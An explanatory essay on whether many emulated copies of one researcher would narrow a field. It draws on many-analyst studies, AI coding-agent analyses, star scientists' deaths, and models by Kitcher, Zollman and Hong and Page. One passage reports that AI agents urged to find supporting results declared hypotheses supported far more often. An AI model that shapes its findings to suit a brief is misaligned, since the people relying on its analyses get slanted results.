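Copies started from one saved state would also lack whatever made the casino players' guesses less alike after several weeks. A fully deterministic emulation would give the same output for the same input, so r would be 1 unless engineers added randomness. On long projects, though, small differences could build up. One copy might open a different paper first and spend a month on an idea that the others never have. Guessing about pearls is too brief for that kind of divergence to develop, so its size can't be estimated from the casino figures.

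### Same data, different researchers

Competent researchers choose different methods to answer the same question. In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

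Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor their peers' ratings of the analyses readily explained who got which result. So an examiner could have confirmed that an analyst was honest, experienced and well regarded, and still have had little idea which answer that analyst's copies would give.

In a larger study of a politically charged question, Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20 of those teams. About 59 percent of the sampled teams' statistical models showed no clear effect, 22 percent showed a significant negative effect and 19 percent a significant positive one.

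A later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau linked the teams' views on immigration to the models they chose and the results they got. That looks like repeatable personal bias, since few people change their politics from day to day. But the difference in results seems to have been small. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, the average estimated effect was −0.013 standard deviations for the teams most opposed to immigration and −0.001 for neutral teams.

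Other fields show the same pattern. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams processed the data the same way. In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. The spread between teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

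Each of these teams analysed the data only once, so the spread between them mixes personal bias with noise. The same team might have left out a variable one day and included it on another. If the casino ratio held for data analysis, noise would account for about a third of the variance in the estimates. Copies of one team would differ only by that third, and the two thirds that come from personal bias would not be visible. This ratio is a guess, but there is little reason to expect a much larger share of noise, because analysts learn their methods over years and tend to keep using them.

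Suppose a project had copied one of the football analysts and asked a hundred copies about the red cards. If that analyst's habits were stable, nearly all the copies would have reported a significant effect, or nearly all would have reported none, and either way the question would have looked settled. The spread among the real teams shows that the conclusion depends on the method, which a hundred similar reports from copies would not reveal. The spread doesn't prove that any team made a mistake, because nobody knows the true size of the effect and several of the methods are defensible.

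### AI analysts

An AI agent can repeat an analysis with no memory of its last attempt, which no human team can do. Runs of one model are therefore the closest thing to copies of one analyst, and several research teams have now run studies like these on AI agents.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents six hypotheses like those in the finance study, along with ten years of trading data for one large American fund. One hundred agents ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. The agents disagreed a good deal, but each model had a stable style. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Someone who ran only Opus, even 50 times, would not have learned from the results that market efficiency could be measured another way.

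Trading volume is an even clearer example. Agents that measured it in dollars found it rose by about 6 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found it fell by about 5 percent. Of the 150 agents, 60 counted shares, so the disagreement was obvious, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. When Gao and Xiao then ran 35 agents on OpenAI's models, all but one counted shares, and the middle half spanned only 1.7 points, even though the question was just as ambiguous.

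All 150 agents also fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares. None worked with relative changes, although 58 percent of the human teams in the finance study had. This may reflect the instructions rather than a shared blind spot, because they asked for an average change per year, which favours a trend line.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) used six models to make 480 attempts at one analysis of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, running each configuration ten times. Runs with the same model, prompt and settings sometimes gave different estimates, even at a "temperature" of zero, which is meant to make a model always pick the most likely next word. The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models handled details such as missing values in a few different ways. Using the football data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic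 Data Science* (2026) compared how strongly human and AI reports supported the hypothesis, on a scale where anything above 50 counted as a yes. The AI reports clustered around 70 and 40, while the human ones were spread more evenly. Copies of a researcher might also have two or three favourite methods, with copies that pick the same method giving nearly the same answer.

Alizadeh and colleagues provide the best evidence against expecting copies to be uniform. They gave the immigration question to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times. To measure variety, they compared pairs of statistical models on 174 decisions, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Two models from the human teams typically scored about 0.45, as did two from Claude Code, so Claude Code's analyses were as varied as those of the human teams. Codex was more uniform, at 0.70. Relying on copies would also have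 made little difference to the final verdict. The hypothesis was unsupported in 18 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 17 of the 20 Codex runs, and 64 of the 72 human teams reached the same conclusion.

Part of Claude Code's variety came from fitting more models, with an average of 53 per run compared with 16 for a human team. By default, it also put two measures of immigration, the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving, into its main model together. None of the 342 models from the sampled human teams did that. An agent can vary its choices widely and still leave out options that many people would take. A quarter of the human teams used multilevel models that group people by country and year, but only one Claude Code run and no Codex run did.

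Copies would share their instructions as well as their habits, and instructions can strongly affect conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three data sets, varying how the prompt described the task. Telling the agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents strongly encouraged to look for supporting results declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told to expect it to fail, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. A careless brief from a project leader could therefore mislead every copy at once, although an honest researcher would presumably resist a request to look for supporting results better than these models did.

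These agents are rough stand-ins for copies of a person. An AI model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it may have picked up a wider range of methods than any one researcher would consider. Most of these experiments also used randomness settings that allow a lot of variation in the model's choices. Both differences suggest that copies of one researcher would vary less than runs of one model. But the agents worked for hours at most, while a researcher can spend months on a problem and change her mind along the way.

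A project with cheap copies of a researcher could tell them to list every defensible method and try each one, instead of relying on them to disagree spontaneously. Gao and Xiao built an AI system that does this for published papers. For each of ten papers, one agent listed between 138 and 266 options covering 10 to 28 decisions, another removed the invalid options, and a third ran a large set of the remaining combinations. The typical cost was $56 a paper. Copies of Rosa could do the same, and would probably uncover a good part of the spread that a simple vote among them would hide. But as Gao and Xiao acknowledge, a method that no agent proposes never gets tried, and Rosa's copies would leave out the methods she hadn't thought of and those she considered indefensible.

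## What happens to a field dominated by one outstanding scientist?

In an ordinary field, other researchers can try the methods that Rosa never thought of. Whether they do may depend on how much one person dominates the field. Economists have studied this by looking at what changes when a leading scientist dies. In the life sciences, people who had never worked with the scientist began to publish more on that scientist's topics, and their additional papers tended to be highly cited.

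### 452 deaths

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) starts with 12,935 elite American life scientists, roughly 5 percent of the profession, who had large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

The economists then defined each star's subfields using a tool in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, that finds papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. They couldn't use who cited or worked with whom, because a death might change both. Each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, together with the papers the tool matched to it, made one subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields, which averaged about 76 papers each by the time of the star's death.

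Research topics grow and fade anyway, so counting papers before and after a star's death isn't enough to show the death's effect. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 control subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Each of these papers came from the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and was by a star of a similar age.

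They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, which measures the change in each group and subtracts one from the other. If output falls from 10 papers a year to 9 in subfields that lost a star, and from 10 to 8 in the matched ones, the estimated effect of the death is one extra paper a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the deaths. The groups had followed the same trend up to the deaths, and the main results also held for sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for.

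Relative to the control subfields, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Output was declining in both groups by then, so much of that rise was a slower decline. Both effects grew over the following years. Former co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the increase among everyone else outweighed their decline. Total output rose by about 5 percent, though an increase of that size could be due to chance.

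### What the newcomers brought

The increase came almost entirely from papers that later drew more citations than most. Azoulay and colleagues sorted the papers by people who had never worked with the star according to how they ranked among all biomedical papers of the same year. Their estimates convert to these percentages:

| Citation rank of the paper | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
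| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of these papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals within it. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. The number of papers citing earlier work from the subfield didn't increase, while the number whose references all came from elsewhere rose by about 14 percent. The newcomers' references were also more recent.

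That matters for copies because it means people could make progress on the star's own questions using literature the subfield had neglected. Copies of Rosa could read more widely than she had, but they would choose what to read using her sense of what is relevant.

These findings don't show that the stars had been wrong. Azoulay told Undark, in *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, that nobody really knows whether the newcomers were turning against the star. Their papers did not seem to displace earlier work. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total. They shifted effort from other topics, so science as a whole may have gained less than the subfields did. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, which fits badly with the idea that stubborn older scientists were holding everyone back.

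### Deterred more than blocked

Few stars were in a position to keep people out of their fields by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Another three edited journals.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders mostly stayed away by choice, because competing with a famous scientist looked like a poor use of their time. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, and by under 4 percent after the deaths of the rest. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman gave Undark a plausible reason, which is that scientists have more ideas than time, so they ask whether an idea is so controversial that it would take too much energy to get it accepted.

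The evidence for deterrence is indirect, since the economists never asked the newcomers why they entered the field. Some may not have known about the death. Journal editors may also have accepted more papers from outsiders because they were getting fewer from the star's circle.

Some fields stayed fairly closed to outsiders after the star was gone. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 22 percent in subfields where the existing papers were loosely related, but by only 7 percent where they clustered tightly on one subject. The increase was also about half as large where the subfield's authors mostly wrote with each other. Where the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels, outsiders' papers did not rise at all, compared with a 14 percent rise elsewhere. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be chance, but they all suggest that a close group with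 shared methods and some control over money can keep a field as it was after the star is gone.

A project run by copies would be such a group from the first day. The copies would agree about methods, work mainly with each other and probably control the budget. Outsiders could conclude that there was no room for them even if the copies weren't hostile.

### What the star's own circle lost

Stars also help the people around them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, 5,267 pairs of star and co-author in all. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

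The economists concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. The largest declines were among co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's and among co-authors of the most highly cited stars. If the cause had been the loss of an influential friend, co-authors of stars with good connections at the NIH should have suffered most, but they lost no more than the others.

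This is a real argument for copying an outstanding researcher. Copies would keep producing ideas after the original had retired or died, and could supply many more collaborators at once. The argument is compatible with the other finding, since one person can greatly help twenty colleagues while leading two hundred strangers to work on something else. Managers would notice the help much more easily, because the papers those strangers would have written in the field don't exist.

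### Do older scientists resist new theories?

The title of the 2019 paper comes from a remark associated with the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If this were generally true, a permanent copy of any scientist would oppose new ideas indefinitely.

Direct tests have given little support to Planck's claim. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age was a minor factor in how quickly scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. A study of geologists found that the older ones had accepted plate tectonics sooner than the younger ones.

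Azoulay and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own results. Scientists lose a lot by ignoring a revolution once the evidence is clear, so most of them accept it. In everyday research no result is decisive, and reputation has more influence on which approach people try next. Copies of Rosa would probably accept convincing proof that she was wrong, but the greater risk is that nobody looks for it, because every copy thinks the question is settled or dull.

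### Copying someone at 30 or at 60

Emulating a person means picking an age as well as a personality. In a study of 12.5 million scientists' careers, published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans found that as scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. Steimer (2026) describes both measures in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. A paper is novel if it draws on areas of research that people had not previously connected. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it was based on, as though it had replaced that work.

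Scientists also tend to cite older work as they age. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the papers a scientist cites get about one month older, on average, with each year of the scientist's career. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's first publication. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors cited older and older literature from the age of 41.

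The papers a scientist cites get older by only a month each year, which adds up to two and a half years over a thirty-year career. If the scientist stopped reading altogether, the cited papers would get older by a full year each year, so most ageing scientists nearly keep up with new work. Copies that a project keeps restarting from one saved state might do worse, because each new copy would have to catch up on everything published since the scan.

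The drop in disruption may also say less about originality than it seems to. The usual index takes the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question (i), the number that cite both it and its references (j), and the number that cite only the references (k):

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can get a respectable score of 0.33 from only three later papers, two that cite it without citing its references and one that cites both. Using the *Science* paper's data, they found that the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq, at 57.5 percent, and Nigeria, at 56 percent. China's share was 26.9 percent, although its researchers had about the same average career age. They argue that the index reflects citing habits, which vary for many reasons. Their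 objection seems right for comparisons between countries, and it makes the age result hard to interpret. It also weakens the evidence that the newcomers to the dead stars' subfields were not disruptive, because that evidence rests on a similar index.

Even if the index is a valid measure, young scientists don't clearly score higher on it. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, examined 206,130 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. They counted papers that strongly displaced earlier work and were not themselves displaced by later papers. The chance of writing such a paper rose from about 1 percent at the start of a career to about 2.2 percent by year 40. Reputation may explain part of this rise, because equally disruptive papers got more citations and grants when their authors were senior. In computer science and mathematics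 the chance fell with age, and alignment research is closer to those subjects than to medicine.

A project choosing when to scan Rosa faces a trade-off that these studies can't settle. At 30 she might be less attached to older ideas, but examiners would have only a few years of work to judge her by. At 60 she would have a long record and better-tested judgement, but also fixed opinions about which problems are worth working on. Every copy would start at the chosen age, whereas an ordinary field has people of 30 and 60 working at once and benefits from the friction between them.

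Part of the ageing effect might not carry over to copies. Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits. If the pressure to repeat oneself comes mainly from an audience, copies inside a closed project would face less of it, because they have no such audience.

### Kelvin and Fisher

Two famous errors show what it can take to correct a brilliant scientist. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the Earth by treating it as a solid ball that had cooled from a molten state. He used the rate at which temperature rises with depth in mines to calculate how long the cooling had taken, and got 20 to 400 million years. He later narrowed this to 20 to 40 million. Many geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed far longer, but they couldn't find a mistake in his physics.

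John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the weak point in 1895. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as it does through surface rock. If the interior carries heat more easily, for instance because it is partly fluid, the same measurements allow an age of billions of years. Perry wrote that when friends interested in geology had asked him to criticise the calculation, he used to tell them it was hopeless to expect Kelvin to have made a mistake. Kelvin did not change his mind. Radioactive dating settled the matter. Bertram Boltwood published rock ages of up to about two billion years in 1907, and in 1956 Clair Patterson used lead in meteorites to put the Earth's age at 4.55 billion.

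Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, rejected the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In the late 1950s he argued that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get the disease. He pointed to data showing that identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. He was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his argument was respectable, since a correlation alone can't rule out a hidden common cause.

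The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill were already following tens of thousands of British doctors and had found that lung cancer deaths rose steadily with the amount smoked. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher's gene argument. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A hidden cause could explain all of that by itself only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found anything close. Fisher died in 1962 without changing his mind.

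A hundred copies of Kelvin could have done Perry's calculation, since it used Kelvin's own mathematics with one assumption changed, but they would have had no reason to doubt that assumption. Perry took the geologists' evidence seriously enough to look for a mistake in Kelvin's argument, whereas Kelvin thought the geologists must be wrong. Copies of Fisher could likewise have easily derived Cornfield's result, but they would probably have worked on twin studies instead.

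Fisher and Kelvin would both have passed almost any test of ability. Vetting might have revealed Fisher's consulting work, but it's hard to see what it would have found in Kelvin. People remember these cases because the famous scientist was wrong, and for each one there may be several forgotten cases where he was right and his critics were wrong. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often copies would be wrong.

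### Would copies have the same effect as a star?

In some ways the comparison with stars makes copies look worse than they would be. A star has a reputation to protect, students to place and grants to renew. Copies need not have these interests, and a project could tell them that overturning Rosa's published views counts as success. Outsiders might also find it less daunting to contradict one of ten thousand copies than the great scientist in person, though this is a guess. But the copies would also have prestige, because the project chose Rosa for being exceptionally trustworthy.

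However, a field can narrow even when no one's prestige is involved. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes an analysis of 41.3 million papers, co-authored by Evans. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. The tools may not have caused all of this, since people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Still, AI tools have no careers to protect, so the finding suggests that the copies' lack of ambition may not be enough to keep a field broad.

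The most important difference is how much of the field each would occupy. In the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, people who had never worked with the star wrote almost nine in ten papers while the star was alive. The 8.6 percent is how much more they published after the star died. If copies did all the research, the project would lose the outsiders' existing work as well as that increase, along with most of the people who might have noticed a mistake. Studies of stars' deaths can't show how large that loss would be, because no star has ever done all the research in a field.

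Star scientists eventually die, and newcomers then try other approaches, whether or not anybody had decided that the old ones were failing. A saved emulation never has to leave, so someone would have to decide to stop using Rosa, probably when her copies were productive and agreed with one another, and when few people outside the project still knew the subject well enough to object. A project could reduce the risk of relying on her for too long by setting an end date in advance, or by paying an outside group to work on the same questions without seeing the copies' answers. The outside group would cost more, but it would keep some of Rosa's potential critics in the field while her copies were still running. Models of scientific communities offer some guidance on how much a variety of approaches is worth.

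## Why might a research community need people who disagree?

Disagreement helps a research community mainly because it leads people to work on ideas that most of their colleagues would reject. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of this, and each works only under certain conditions. Copies of one researcher could get part of the benefit by deliberately dividing their work, but only among ideas the researcher has thought of.

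### Choosing the less likely method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. All the chemists are rational, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model building would have worked.

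In one version of the mathematics, a method has a chance P of working if unlimited people use it, and n people get part of the way there:

chance of success with n people = P(1 − e^(−kn))

Here k measures how quickly adding people raises a method's chance of success. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances of success can be added together.

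Suppose there are ten chemists, P is 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for model building, and k is 0.3. A chemist working alone has a 16 percent chance with X-rays and an 8 percent chance with models, so each would choose X-rays. The group does better if some of them don't:

| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 9 | 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
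| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0 | 10 | 29% |

The tenth chemist on X-rays adds only about one percentage point to the chance of success, while the first to build models adds about eight. With N chemists, Kitcher's formula for the best number to put on the likelier method is (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂)/2k, which gives 6.2 here. At least one chemist should build models if that method's prospects are above about 4 percent.

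Dividing researchers between methods isn't always best, because some methods make no progress until a critical mass of people use them. In Kitcher's model, if it would take the entire workforce to realise the prospects of even one such method, everybody should work on the better one.

Ordinary scientists may divide the work for selfish reasons. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all ten chemists use X-rays, each has a 5.7 percent chance of winning. A chemist who switched to building models alone would have a 7.8 percent chance. Chemists keep switching until eight use X-rays and two build models, at which point nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 68 percent, close to the best possible.

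### Could copies divide the work on purpose?

Copies of Rosa could go straight to the six–four split without a prize. Kitcher describes "altruistically rational" scientists, who will work on a theory they consider inferior if that helps the community reach its goal. He thinks this asks a lot of real people, but copies with shared aims might do it readily. They could also move fifty at a time to a method that needs a critical mass, whereas in an ordinary community nobody wants to switch first.

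With many copies, it also makes sense to try methods that Rosa considers very unlikely to work. Suppose she thinks model building has only a 3 percent chance of working, not 30. Under Kitcher's model, ten copies would all work on X-rays. With a hundred copies, 45 would build models, because one more copy on X-rays would add almost nothing. Even a large project would still assign nobody to a method that she considers impossible or has never thought of.

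The sums are less favourable when the choice is between two theories, because Kitcher counts effort spent on a false theory as a loss. Suppose having everyone work on the true theory is worth 100 points, and having everyone work on the false one is worth −100. Dividing the work has a 50 percent chance of settling which theory is true. That result is worth 60 points because it comes later, so dividing is worth 30. If Rosa gives her favourite theory a 55 percent chance of being true, backing it alone is worth 55 − 45 = 10, so she divides the work. If she gives it 90 percent, backing it alone looks worth 90 − 10 = 80, so she doesn't. An overconfident Rosa would put every copy on one theory, and each copy would agree with the calculation. In a field of different people, someone would probably be working on the other theory.

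Copies might also be bad at working on a theory they don't believe. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit, who believed in continental drift, went on developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. A copy of Rosa who was working on a theory only because a manager had told her to might read every early failure as proof that she had been right to doubt it. In Kitcher's terms, k would then be lower for that theory, so the project would need more copies to make the same progress. Nobody has measured how much lower, and some people are good at developing ideas they doubt.

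Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone knows each method's prospects. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model. Their alternative, outlined in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, treats possible approaches as a landscape that scientists can learn about only by exploring it. If research is like that, copies can't calculate in advance how best to divide themselves among the approaches.

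### Giving up on the better treatment

One scientist's unlucky results can mislead others who are still learning which method works. Zollman (2007) simulated this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with an example about doctors. Drug A is an old treatment that works half the time. Drug B is new, and the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better. Each doctor starts with a randomly chosen belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. The doctors then repeat these steps:

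1. Each doctor whose belief is above 0.5 prescribes B, and the rest prescribe A.
2. Each treats a batch of patients and counts the successes.
3. Each looks at her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with, and updates her belief using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The simulation ends when every doctor uses A or every doctor is almost certain that B is better. If they all use A, they stop learning about B, so they never find out that they were wrong.

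In an example with invented numbers, drug B works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and two doctors each believe with probability 0.6 that it's the better drug. Each gives it to ten patients. B in fact works 60 percent of the time, but the first doctor is unlucky and sees three successes, while the second sees five. If they share their results, they have eight successes in twenty, both beliefs fall to about 0.23, and both give up on B for good. If they don't share, the first doctor gives up, but the second still believes 0.6 and keeps using B. Her later results will probably be better, and she can eventually use them to persuade the first doctor to try B again.

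Zollman compared networks in which every scientist sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse option. In a 2010 follow-up, he found that diversity of opinion also lasts longer if scientists start with extreme beliefs, because they need more evidence to change their minds. Combining sparse networks with extreme starting beliefs is worse than using either alone, according to a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, because the disagreement then lasts too long. Zollman favours "transient" diversity, which lasts long enough to prevent a hasty decision and then gives way to agreement.

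### How often would that happen?

Zollman had made the two treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000 trials, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and the advantage was gone at 52.5 percent.

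Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring reached it 100 percent of the time but took 1,977 rounds on average. Limiting communication helped noticeably only when the options were hard to tell apart, the group was small, or each batch of data was small. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites some experiments with people in which groups with fewer links also did better, especially on complex tasks.

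Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that a community has better ways to avoid a hasty decision than ignoring good data. It could require more evidence before dropping a treatment, or its members could sometimes try the option they think is worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, groups whose members explored often enough did better with full communication than with less.

These criticisms seem right, but they concern a community that already has a variety of beliefs, and copies would all start with the same belief. If ten different doctors are each equally likely to start out favouring A or B, independently of one another, the chance that all ten favour A is 1 in 1,024. For ten copies of one doctor, it is 1 in 2. When they all favour A, nobody ever tries B, so the copies would never discover a difference between the treatments, however large the difference or the batches.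 Limiting their communication wouldn't help, since no copy would have any results for B to withhold.

If all ten copies believe B is better, they all try it and collect plenty of data. Their results will differ by chance, so keeping them apart for a while could preserve some variety, as it does for the two doctors.

A project could avoid the worst of this by ordering a few copies to test B whatever they think of it. That is probably easier than persuading independent doctors to do the same, and it would solve the problem completely in the model, where A and B are the only options.

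The models leave out disagreement about standards. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) objects that the models assume scientists with the same evidence will agree on how good each approach is. In practice, one scientist may value a theory for its precise predictions while another dislikes it because it explains so little. Copies of Rosa would have the same standards as well as the same starting beliefs, so a model that includes only beliefs understates how alike they are.

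### Do varied teams beat the best people?

Kitcher and Zollman show why a community might want some people to pursue unpopular options. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make the bolder claim that a varied team can beat a team of the best individuals.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) contains a small example in which a weaker solver helps where a copy of the best one can't. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Rosa, the best solver, can improve a to b and c to d, but gets stuck at b. A colleague can only improve b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, Rosa ends on 75 points and the colleague on about 69. Starting from a, Rosa reaches b and stops, and a copy of her would stop there too. But the colleague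 can take b to c, and Rosa can then take c to d.

Hong and Page's theorem makes these assumptions:

- There is one best solution, and no solver always finds it.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The theorem then compares two teams of equal size. One is a random draw from the available types of solver. The other consists of the best performers from a separate and much larger random draw. For some sizes of the team and the larger draw, the random team does better. A big enough random team almost certainly includes every type of solver, so somebody can always make the next improvement. If the larger draw is big enough, it contains so many copies of the single best solver that they fill the other team.

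In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have equal value, as she showed with a counterexample. Once that is fixed, the conclusion follows trivially from the assumptions that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. In her illustration of the proof with six solvers, 50 rolls of a die choose the random team, and 10,000 rolls find 50 copies of the best solver. Thompson wrote that an employer would have to be able to make large numbers of clones of each applicant to use the theorem for hiring.

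That makes the theorem useless to most employers, but a project that can copy Rosa does face a choice between many copies of the best person and a mixture of people. However, the theorem assumes that any number of copies does exactly as well as one, because each copy starts where the last one stopped and has nothing to add. Thompson called this "strikingly restrictive and artificial", since it rules out an intelligent division of work. Romaniega makes the same point by imagining a magic wand that could create either one Terence Tao or a hundred to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a then-unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. On Hong and Page's assumptions, the other 99 Taos would be useless.

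The theorem exaggerates the case against copying, because copies of a person could split up the work and search in parallel. Its assumption is realistic only for problems where every copy would get stuck at the same place.

### The simulation and its defenders

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which their defenders consider the stronger evidence. They placed 2,000 points around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three does. Each team works in relay, with each solver starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can reach a higher value.

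A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten best. The random group averaged 94.5 to the best group's 92.6 with steps of up to 12, and 96.1 to 93.5 with steps of up to 20. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck at the same points.

Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. Teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random team. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reply that other diverse teams regularly beat random ones and that Page and others easily repaired the error in the theorem. In their own replication, with teams of nine, the random team won on 97.6 percent of 1,000 circles.

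However, Grim and colleagues don't think the best solvers in this simulation count as experts. The values are random, so a solver who does well on one circle does no better than anyone else on the next, and the winners are just the luckiest. When the researchers gave nearby points similar values, some solvers did well on one circle after another, and teams of those solvers usually beat more varied teams. Rosa would be an expert in this sense, because a project would choose her for having succeeded on many different problems. That makes the simulation with random values a weaker argument against copying her.

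*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicated Hong and Page's work, and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson that survives most of the criticism, that picking the best individuals isn't automatically the right way to build a team. The type of problem seems to matter too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while individual ability mattered more for hard technical or mathematical problems.

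Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, built a simpler model in which ability and variety both help and the best team doesn't have to be all clones. There are 20 possible skills. A person's strength in each skill, from 0 to 1, is their chance of making progress with it when a problem calls for it. Only one of the 20 skills helps on the hardest problems, while all of them help on the easiest.

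Suppose two people each have two skills at strength 0.5. They make progress on 7.5 percent of the hardest problems if they have the same skills, and on 10 percent if their skills are all different. A pair with the same two skills at strength 0.7 makes progress on 9.1 percent, so on these problems having different skills makes up for having weaker ones. On the easiest problems the stronger pair does better, with 99 percent against 94.

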